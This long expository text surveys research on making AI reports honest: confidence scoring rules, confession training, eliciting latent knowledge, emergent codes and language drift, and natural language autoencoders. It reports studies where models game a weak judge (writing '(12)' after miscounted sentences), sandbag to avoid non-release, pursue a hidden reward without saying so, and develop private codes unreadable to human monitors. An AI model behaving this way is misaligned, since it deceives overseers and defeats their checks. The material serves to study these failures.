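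Much of today's training doesn't score confidence. Developers commonly train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knew, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that this reward does nothing to discourage confident errors. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

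If developers use the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, report a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prevents this by adding a reward for a right answer. The total is then *a* − (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the reported confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model honestly reports *q* = *p*, the expected total is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right earns 0.81 on average and one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence.

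The paper derives this reward by averaging over users who tolerate different amounts of risk. The user in the Confidence Game example gains 10(*a* − 0.6) by delegating instead of doing the task herself. Other users might have a threshold *t* other than 0.6 and delegate whenever *q* is above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common and each user who delegates gains *a* − *t*, the average gain across all users is *aq* − *q*²/2. Twice this amount is *a* − (*q* − *a*)², because *a*² equals *a* when *a* is 0 or 1, so the model's reward is proportional to the average benefit users get from its report.

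The Brier score also rewards informative reports. An agent in the Confidence Game that reported 0.54 on every task would be perfectly calibrated, since 54 percent of its attempts would succeed, but its reports wouldn't show which tasks it was more likely to succeed at. Its average Brier loss would be 0.248, compared with 0.162 for an agent that truthfully reported 0.9 on some tasks and 0.3 on the others.

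*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a similar method from 2025 that combines correctness with a proper score. Newer variants continue to appear, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. All of these methods reward a match between stated confidence and results, whether or not the model reaches that match by consulting its own internal state.

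A scoring rule works only if the model's other rewards don't depend on its report. Suppose the agent still earns its fee of 2 when the user delegates, which happens if the reported chance is above 0.6, and a developer subtracts some multiple of the Brier loss. An agent whose true chance is 0.3 has to exaggerate by 0.3, which adds 0.09 to its expected loss, so the multiple has to exceed 22 to deter it. If the true chance is 0.55, a report just above 0.6 adds only 0.0025, and the multiple has to exceed 800. However large the multiple, an agent whose true chance is close enough to the threshold still gains by exaggerating slightly. Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the fee out of training, but that is harder when the same training rewards answers that users like.

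### Fines and refunds

Users in the Confidence Game can't influence training, but they see failures on the tasks they delegate, so they could demand compensation. A full refund isn't enough to discourage bluffing, because an agent that bluffs on a hard task still keeps the fee of 2 with probability 0.3 and loses nothing otherwise, while an honest "low" earns it nothing.

A fine deters the bluff only if it is larger than what the agent received. Let *F* be the fine for a failed "high". A bluff earns 2 − 0.7*F* on average, which is negative if *F* is above 2.86. An honest "high" earns 2 − 0.1*F* on average, which is positive if *F* is below 20. With any fine between these two amounts, the agent does best to report truthfully, because a false "high" fails seven times as often as a true one.

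A costly signal can stay honest without common interest if senders lose more than they gain by sending it falsely but still benefit from sending it truthfully. In the mating game that Shea and colleagues discuss, the loss is too small to stop every low-quality male from signaling.

An AI model has no money to lose, so the fine has to be either a lower reward in training or a charge to the company that sells the model. In both cases, someone has to recognize the failure. A user who receives a plausible but wrong legal summary may not notice the error, and so may never ask for a refund.

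### A separate reward for confessing

A developer who can't remove every other stake from the main answer can ask for a second report that has none. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a method. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, OpenAI prompted it for a "confession". It had to list the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, judge whether the answer had followed each one, and name any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score didn't affect the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore cheat, keep the reward for cheating, and get another for admitting it. The method aims to remove the roofer's kind of bias from the confession.

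In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. Most of these cases involved misunderstandings, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected.

A model that cheats on a task might also lie in its confession, since the reward model that judges confessions can be fooled too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. If falsely denying the trick would also succeed half the time, confessing earns more as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. The judge should be easy to convince, because the model can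 point to the trick in its own code.

OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of prescribed lengths, with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge accepted it. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

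It is less clear how much of the improvement is honesty. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, the main change was that the model more often stated a fault outright instead of saying it was unsure whether one had occurred. The model may simply have become more thorough. A stronger test would be to start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether the training stops it. Results on one of their tests also got worse. In that test, they told the model that a score above 50 percent would prevent its release, and some models then answered questions wrongly on purpose. After the training, the models often admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

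Later work produces the second report in other ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly and keeps them switched off while the model writes its main answer. Developers can then train these weights as strictly as they like without affecting the model's ordinary work. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a simpler method, prompting a model for a structured self-report alongside its answer, with no special training. The report matched the answer and so added little. This was a single case study, but the result is what one would expect if nothing rewards the second report separately.

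Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) asked models about their goals after they had been trained on the outputs of 14 models with deliberately implanted quirks. How often they confessed depended heavily on the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, and the question largely determined its details. A judge that rewarded every admission would encourage false confessions, so the judge has to look for evidence.

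### When people supply the outcome

All of these remedies need a way to establish what is true. A mathematics problem has an answer key, but for a question like "Is this plan safe?", developers often have only human judgment, and a scoring rule will then teach the model to predict that judgment.

Suppose a model's confidence reports are scored with the Brier score. The model's internal state implies a 0.3 chance that a plan is safe, but the plan looks good and a human rater will call it safe with probability 0.9. If the rater's verdict counts as the outcome, reporting 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.45, while reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but it rewards the model for reporting the probability that the rater approves rather than the probability that the plan is safe.

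*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, examines this problem by imagining an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore train an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

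Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from training on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer. The direct translator converts the AI's own representation into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator ignores any tampering and works out what a person who saw the predicted video would believe.

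| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, video shows it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond gone, video shows it gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, video faked perfectly | Gone | Safe | Safe, if anyone labeled it |

In the first two cases both reporters get a perfect score, so more such examples can't separate them. If a case like the third enters the training data with a wrong label, the simulator scores better. In signaling terms, the simulator uses one word for two states, a safe diamond and a perfectly hidden theft. The people who set the rewards can't tell these states apart, so training doesn't reward the reporter for distinguishing them. Skinner's community had the same problem with feelings that showed no outward sign.

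More sensors would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them, since a more capable AI might fool those too. They wanted a training method that works even in the worst case. *ELK Proposal*, a response to their report, states this requirement in terms of training loss. A reporter shouldn't be able to reach the lowest loss if it calls the diamond safe when the AI has clearly represented the theft.

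The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions. One idea was to reward a reporter if its answers are hard to predict from what people can see, or if they change when the AI's internal state changes, since a simulator's answers depend only on the video. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, so its answers could vary with the state without describing it.

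Another entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, makes the AI predict the video from the reporter's answers. If some training cases require more understanding than people have, a human simulator should do worse than a translator, because its answers leave out information that the prediction needs. But accurate predictions don't require answers that are true in English. On questions that no person can label, the two parts of the network could develop a private code in which "the diamond is safe" stands for anything that helps the prediction.

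Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it is hard. Four years after their report, people were still arguing about the same two reporters, now in connection with confessions. In a reply to Barak and colleagues, one critic accepted that confessing honestly is probably easiest for a model today but doubted that this would last. The difficult cases are those in which a model does something wrong that people would hardly notice and then reports what a person would have concluded. The calculation about false denials also supports the critic's doubt, because a denial that passes 99 percent of the time earns more reward than a complicated confession that the judge understands only 95 percent of the time.

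A more hopeful reply was that training on human text has already taught language models to write as an honest person would, among many other ways of writing, so later training only has to strengthen that tendency and can tolerate some wrong labels. The objection is that the wrong labels are systematic. In easy cases, a label that rewards telling the truth rewards the simulator equally, and where the simulator's answer differs from the truth, the wrong labels favor the simulator.

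Another suggestion was to keep the model uncertain about what its raters know. In the example of the plan, suppose that developers use the Brier score and secretly establish the truth in half of the cases, relying on the rater in the other half. If the model can't tell which cases are which, its best report falls from 0.9 to 0.6, halfway to the honest 0.3. If it can tell, its best report is 0.3 where the developers know the truth and 0.9 elsewhere.

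## Do networks trained to communicate keep to human meanings?

In the contest over hidden knowledge, a private code between two parts of a network was a hypothetical concern, though researchers had already seen real networks invent such codes. These networks shared a reward, unlike the bargaining pairs with partly opposed interests, so neither side could gain by misleading the other. But the reward depended only on whether the receiver chose correctly, not on whether the networks used symbols the way people use words.

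### Symbols for photographs

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two networks to play Lewis's game with photographs. Both networks see the same two photographs of different kinds of objects, but only the sender is told which one is the target. It sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and picks one, and both networks get a reward of 1 if it picks the target. The photographs showed 463 kinds of objects from 20 broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. An image-recognition network had already turned each photograph into a list of numbers.

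After training, every pair of networks succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. One type of sender used up to 58 of its 100 symbols, while another used only two. To see whether the symbols followed human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them, then measured the share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group. With 58 symbols the share was 46 percent, 27 points more than random assignment would give. Even the codes with two symbols exceeded chance by 15 points, because they roughly separated living things from nonliving things.

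The symbols might still have stood for something like color, which also differs between categories. In a second version, the two networks therefore saw different photographs of the same kinds of objects, such as a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver. The better type of sender still succeeded every time. In one comparable setup, the share of objects in the majority category rose from 41 to 45 percent, but its margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points. This is weak evidence that using different photographs made the symbols more like words.

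Two years later, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games and examined the networks' internal vectors. For every pair of images, they measured how similar the two vectors were in the sender, in the receiver and in the original input. In the successful runs of the first game, the sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but each network's correlated with the input's at only 0.33. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while images of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 in the sender. The two networks had come to represent images in nearly the same way, but not in a way a person would recognize.

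Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on identical photographs still succeeded 95 percent of the time, and networks trained on different photographs 87 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Switching the target to the other noise image changed the sender's most likely symbol in more than 99 percent of pairs. A symbol therefore seems to have meant something like "the image with more of some property" rather than "dog". Bouchacourt and Baroni could not identify the property and called it inscrutable.

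Success on noise shows that the networks could manage without concepts. They may also have learned something about objects, but the avocado result, too, suggests that they weren't relying on concepts. Both results fit the earlier finding that symbols partly followed categories. If animals and vehicles differ on average in some simple visual property, a symbol that tracks the property will appear more often with one of them. Someone studying the code might translate that symbol as "animal" and be right more often than chance, but still be wrong about what the sender was responding to.

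Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to tie the symbols to English. The sender spent half of its time practicing labeling photographs with 100 object names instead of playing the game. When the target was one of those objects, the sender now used exactly the right name 47 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance.

They then trained a sender in the same way but had it play with a new set of photographs, and put people in the receiver's place. The people saw two photographs and the English word for the sender's symbol, and picked the right photograph 68 percent of the time. Most of these photographs didn't clearly show any of the 100 objects, so the sender had to use its symbols more loosely. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, for example, and all ten people who saw the word chose correctly. The networks themselves almost never failed at this game, so the symbols carried much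 information that people didn't get from the English words.

### Which groups of things are easy to name

People and networks may also differ in which things they treat as similar. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) tested how this affects the learning of new words. Simple learning programs received five example pictures for each of three nonsense words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". All the programs used vectors from the same image network, whose weights stayed fixed. The simplest program averaged the vectors for each word and labeled a new picture with the word whose average was nearest.

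When each word stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs or ships, this program named 94 percent of new pictures correctly. When a word covered two categories that the image network represented similarly, accuracy was 85 percent. It fell to 65 percent for less similar pairs and to 53 percent for very different ones. Guessing would give only 33 percent, although Vera describes 53 percent as approaching chance.

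Things that look alike are often related, so Vera ran a second experiment to separate the effects of appearance and relatedness. It used 100 pairs of categories and took their relatedness from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Pairs that looked alike were slightly easier to learn, reaching 88 percent compared with 82 percent for pairs that looked different. Both figures were the same whether or not the pairs were related, and relatedness had no detectable effect once Vera took appearance into account. A word for "things used in a kitchen" could therefore be hard for such a program to learn, though people find it natural.

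Vera also had several programs learn from different examples and get feedback by comparing their labels. Even without the feedback, all the programs agreed on 93 percent of test pictures. Feedback raised this to 98 percent but hardly changed the averages each program had stored for its words. Most of the agreement came from the image network they shared. A person and a language model have no such shared source, so we can't expect them to agree as easily. Even if they did agree on words, that alone wouldn't show that they group things in the same way.

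### Making a code break into parts

The networks in these games used each symbol on its own, whereas people build messages from parts they can recombine. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for the conditions under which networks develop such messages. One network, the answerer, sees an object with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as a green dotted square. The other, the questioner, must find out two of these attributes, say color and shape. It asks two one-symbol questions, gets a one-symbol answer to each, and then names the two values.

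The networks achieved nearly perfect rewards on the training objects in every version of the game, but they used very different codes. In the first version, each network had 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a serial number for the object. Two answers allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 serial numbers, far more than enough for the 64 objects. The pair had no agreed number for objects that weren't in the training set, and it succeeded on those only 25.6 percent of the time.

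Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three questions and twelve answers. The questioner used its first question to name both attributes at once, and the answerer spread the 16 possible results over its two answers. People would probably use one question for each attribute and one answer for each value. In the networks' code, a symbol's meaning depended on the task and on whether the symbol came first or second.

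A human-like code emerged only in the third version, where the answerer had four symbols and Kottur and colleagues erased its memory after each answer. One question always asked for the color, another for the shape and the third for the style. A given answer to the color question always meant the same color. The pair still made mistakes with new objects, but in their examples the wrong answers about color were other colors.

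These restrictions leave no other perfect code, provided that the second question doesn't depend on the first answer. Each task has 4 × 4 = 16 possible results, and two answers, each one of four symbols, allow exactly 16 combinations, so each combination has to stand for a different result. Suppose the questioner asks Y and X to learn the shape and color, and Y and Z to learn the shape and style. The answer to Y can't depend on the style in the first task or on the color in the second, because no combinations are left over to express them. If the answerer has no memory of other questions, it answers Y the same way in both tasks, so its answer can depend only on the shape.

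The human-like code thus came from the restrictions. The common interest of the two networks was the same in all three versions.

### Language models that invent a code

Language models can play such games without further training, because they can read a record of earlier rounds and adjust. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects, each red or blue, round or square, and small or large. In each round both copies saw four of the objects, and the sender described one of them, the target, with a code of two or three letters. Both copies were then told which object was the target.

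All pairs could see their last 20 rounds. In some pairs, each model also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote after every round. The table gives the average success rate over the last 50 rounds. Guessing would give 25 percent.

| Number of possible codes | Last 20 rounds only | With a private notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 75% | 87% |
| 64 | 58% | 76% |

The pairs did worst with eight codes, which is just enough for eight objects. If the sender used one code for two objects early on, it had no clearly spare code to fix this with, and the pair usually stayed stuck. Kottur and colleagues had obtained a human-like code by removing all spare capacity, but their networks could practice for far longer.

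With 27 three-letter codes, pairs succeeded about 65 percent of the time with or without the notebook. These averages come from only three runs each, or eight runs with eight codes. Some senders changed the meaning of established codes in their notebooks, so what the receiver had learned no longer applied. With the same 27 codes, pairs did best, succeeding 83 percent of the time, when both members could consult a public table of the codes that had worked so far.

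Most pairs memorized whole codes. One sender, however, wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" in its notebook and combined the letters to make its messages. The receiver just kept a list of whole codes, yet the pair succeeded 88 percent of the time. Freeborn's distinction applies here, because the sender's messages had parts but the receiver learned each one as a single label.

Talebirad and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, in which each generation of language models learned its code from the one before. At first each signal named a whole object, but over the generations parts of the signals came to have their own meanings. A learner that sees only some of the signals can work out the rest if they follow a pattern, so patterned codes are easier to pass on. In both studies the models played only with other models, so the results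 don't show whether people could have learned these codes.

### Messages about the sender's own state

A code can also describe something about the sender. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, which argued that success at a task gives messages a public standard, includes experiments on how such codes arise. Two small networks each receive a private state with one of three values, which they see only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each network must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. It can also send one of six symbols or stay silent. The networks have never seen human text and have no symbol for "I".

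In all ten training runs, the messages came to carry information mainly about the sender's own state. The networks chose the right action for their partner's state 91 percent of the time with messages and 33 percent of the time without them, the same rate as guessing.

This is because each network needs to know its partner's state to act correctly and can learn it only from the partner's messages. It can already see the other facts it needs, such as the step number. Since there is room for only one symbol per step, the pair earns the most reward by using it to communicate the missing state.

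The task didn't determine which symbol stood for which state, and no two runs produced the same code. When the experimenters paired senders with receivers from different runs, the messages barely helped on average, and in 51 of 90 pairings the results were worse than with no messages.

The experimenters then gave each network an echo of its own last message, which they sometimes altered, and penalized it slightly for speaking. If the echo differed from the message, the network was 23 percentage points more likely to speak again at the next step. Its new message also helped the partner choose correctly. The response depended on the echo reflecting the network's own current message. Networks that received echoes from a different game during training ignored them, and networks trained without an echo didn't develop the response.

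In another version, both networks' messages came back in random order without labels. An altered copy of a network's own message still raised that network's chance of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for an altered copy of its partner's message, so the networks had learned which message was their own. When a network's state changed partway through a game, it usually sent the symbol for the new state instead of repeating the old one.

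These networks reported on themselves because their partners needed the information and the reward depended on it. A language model would face similar pressure if its reward depended on users knowing when to check an answer. But the experimenters supplied the networks' private state as an input, whereas a language model may be unable to access its uncertainty when it produces words.

### How English changes under training

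Networks that begin with English words can end up with a private code. Researchers call this language drift, and Lee, Cho and Kiela designed a translation game in 2019 to study it. The sender translates a French sentence into English. The receiver sees only the English and translates it into German. Both networks first learn from human translations, then train together on picture captions, where they are scored only on the quality of the German.

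*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used this game to test a remedy. Both translations were scored with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The table shows the scores before and after joint training, including those for the remedy.

| Training | German score | English score |
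|---|---|---|
| None after the human translations | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Only the receiver continues to learn | 21.0 | 29.4 |
| Both learn, and only the German counts | 27.0 | 19.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | about 29 |

When both networks learned, the German score rose by 11 points and the English score fell by 10. The sender began to repeat words and final periods, and for rare words it produced strings such as "cfighting" and "acacgame". A rule that kept the English no longer than the French slowed the drift but still left the English score 6 points lower. The last method in the table did well on both languages, so the German could improve without making the English bad.

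The reward is the same for any code that leads to the right German sentence, so if the sender changes a word and the receiver adjusts, they lose no reward.

Lu and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift, following a 2020 paper by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman. Structural drift affects grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Semantic drift changes what words mean. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues found "an old teaching" used for "an old man". The German translation can still be correct if the receiver has learned to translate the phrase that way. In functional drift, the words no longer match what the speaker does. A bargaining program might agree to one deal in normal English and then carry out another.

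People can often work out what "is cat?" means, but "an old teaching" is more likely to mislead them because it is correct English for something else. Functional drift may leave no trace in the text. Lu and colleagues cite several studies, including the 2020 paper, as evidence that agents with drifted language do poorly when their partner is human.

### Learning from a teacher for a short time

Their remedy builds on research into how languages pass from one generation to the next. It alternates between practicing the task and imitating the result:

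1. Start with a "student" pair, a sender and a receiver that have learned from human translations.
2. Copy both networks to make a "teacher" pair.
3. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time, so that they improve but drift a little.
4. Have the teacher sender translate many French sentences into English.
5. Train the student sender for a limited time to imitate these translations.
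6. Let the student receiver adapt to the new student sender, then return to the second step.

The method depends on keeping the imitation short. A student that can't copy everything should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's English first and miss many of its oddities. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's sentences than to the teacher's. The method holds back the drift only while it runs. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German continued to improve.

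A smaller game with an invented language made it easier to vary the timing. The objects had five properties with five possible values each, and every value had its own word. Interrupting the teachers' practice too soon kept the students from improving at the task, while letting it run too long meant the language had already drifted when the students began to imitate it. Longer imitation made the language worse, as the explanation predicts, when the students copied the teacher's probabilities for every word instead of just its most likely choices.

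The method preserved grammar better than meaning. To measure meaning, Lu and colleagues had a program use the English sentence to pick the matching photograph out of 20. The program's accuracy stayed level throughout training while the sentences became more probable as English, so language that reads better may be no more accurate.

A more obvious remedy is to mix human translations into the joint training. With a small weight on the human examples, the German was as good as with seeded iterated learning, but the English drifted. With the largest weight tested, the English was as much as 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was 3.6 points worse. Another option is to penalize a network when its word choices move away from those of an ordinary language model. Developers also use such a penalty when they train networks to describe activations in English.

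In the follow-up study *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained the networks for longer and found weaknesses in both methods. When human examples were mixed into the training, the English held up at first but collapsed after about 150,000 steps, when the task and the human examples began to push the sender's weights in opposite directions. Emphasizing the human examples more only delayed the collapse. With seeded iterated learning, the English stayed regular and didn't collapse, but the sender gave lower probabilities to what human translators had written.

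The researchers then combined the methods by giving the human examples to the teachers and letting the students only imitate. This avoided the collapse and gave the best English scores, with German about as good as before. The combined method was still worse at predicting human translations than mixing in human examples alone. All of these scores come from programs, so they measure how closely the English resembles human English, not whether a person would have acted on it correctly.

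### The listener makes a difference

With larger pretrained models, training for communication can even improve the English. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) trained one model to write a caption of up to 32 tokens that a second model used to find the captioned photograph in a large set. The first model's reward was the probability that the second gave to the correct photograph. After this training, captions by Qwen-VL, an open model that handles images and text, scored about two points higher on the paper's main BLEU measure, although the training used no new human captions.

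The result depended on how hard the game was and on who was listening. Using a smaller speaker, Dutta and Dukkipati varied both:

| Photographs to choose from | Listener's language model | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Phi-2 (2.8 billion weights) | 31.2 |
| 400 | Phi-2 | 23.9 |
| 150 | Phi-2 | 15.0 |
| 50 | Phi-2 | 9.1 |
| 15 | Phi-2 | 3.4 |
| 1,250 | GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) | 0.6 |

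With only 15 photographs, naming the main colors was often enough, and the captions hardly mentioned anything else. A larger set contains more photographs with the same colors, so the speaker has to describe what the photographs show. Making the game harder can therefore separate states that would otherwise require the same action.

In the last row, which used the weaker listener, the captions became gibberish to human readers, yet the right photograph was among the listener's ten best guesses 80 percent of the time. The speaker had found strings of words that worked on this particular listener. A stronger language model probably responds to English more as people do, so fewer such strings would work on it. But the experiment compared only two listeners, and even a strong one may have peculiarities that a speaker could learn to exploit with long training.

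### Reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text to learn how the model arrived at its answer. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning is like the English in the translation game. It helps produce the rewarded output, but the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone else can follow it. The same network writes and uses the text, as Ann would if she wrote notes to herself. Her notes would make her speaking and listening consistent with each other, but she could write them in any code.

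A large language model has learned from far more English than the translation networks had, so its reasoning may drift more slowly. Ordinary phrasing may also work best for the model, since it learned to reason from text written that way. But dropping small words, as in "is cat?", would do little harm to its reasoning, and developers who also reward short reasoning would directly encourage it. Changes in meaning would be harder to notice than missing words because the text could still read well.

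The translation game suggests a test. Researchers could save a model's reasoning at several stages of training, remove the final answers, and ask people or an unrelated model to supply them. If the model's own answers improve over training while the outside readers' answers get worse, then those readers can no longer get from the words what the model gets from them. Checking how natural the text sounds wouldn't be enough, because "an old teaching" would pass.

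## Does translating activations into English give a true description?

A model's reasoning text contains only what the model writes down before it answers. To study what the text leaves out, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks, called natural language autoencoders, to put activations into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In each pair, one network describes an activation in a few short passages, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the original, but what the description says could still be false.

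### From numbers to text and back

A network called the verbalizer writes the description. It starts as a copy of the model under study and gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector. A language model converts every token of its prompt into a vector, so the activation can take the place of one token's vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, which together make up an "explanation".

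The other network, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off after the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a small learned formula turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Training tries to bring the estimate as close to the original as possible. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the explanation and R(*z*) the estimate, the loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

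L = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

This number means little by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the loss of a crude method that ignores the explanation and always guesses the average activation, *h̄*. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The fraction is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than the crude method and 1 if it is perfect. For example, if the crude method has a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor a loss of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

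Training can't begin with plain copies of the model, because a verbalizer that has never been given an activation in place of a token writes nonsense. The researchers gave both networks a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. Claude was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activation. After the warm start, pairs of networks typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

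In the main training, the verbalizer writes explanations, and those that lead to better estimates of the activations become more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning to make these estimates from the explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from its word choices after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even though the reconstructions improved. The finished pairs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

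### A game without the reader

The two networks are playing a signaling game. The activation is the state, the explanation is the signal, and the estimate is the receiver's act. Both networks gain when the estimate gets closer to the original, so they have a common interest. The person who later reads the explanation isn't a player, and the reward doesn't depend on what that person understands.

As in Lewis's game, a mirror-image code would therefore score just as well. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. Every estimate would stay the same. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this for any one-to-one rewriting σ of the texts. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

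(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The reversal cancels out the rewriting, so even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader who takes the words at face value will understand them correctly. The proof does not establish whether better scores tend to come with clearer text in practice.

The warm start and the penalty favor whichever of these codes is closest to the wording the verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries. Swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" would move the verbalizer away from that wording. But the penalty only keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier wording, whether or not that wording was accurate.

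To look for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which means that little of the information was hidden in the exact wording.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes in much smaller networks. The networks described texts built from templates, so Dingeto knew every fact that an activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Changing that wording made its estimate noticeably worse in 53 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 23 percent for a reconstructor trained separately. Both reconstructors relied on the true wording.

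Denamganaï tested the published pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, by giving each reconstructor the other model's explanations. With Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor was as good as Qwen's own at finding a true account of a conversation. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's in one version of the test, so the Gemma pair had developed some usage of its own. But even the reconstructors trained with the verbalizers did poorly at finding the true account from the explanations, so a private code can't be the main reason for the poor results.

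### What the explanations have revealed

Some of the best evidence for the method comes from editing an explanation and watching what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave the original and edited explanations to the reconstructor, subtracted one estimate from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point, a technique called steering.

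With strong enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A model steered with a text full of mice might simply become more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. But the behavior was fragile and didn't reappear when they used Anthropic's public interface.

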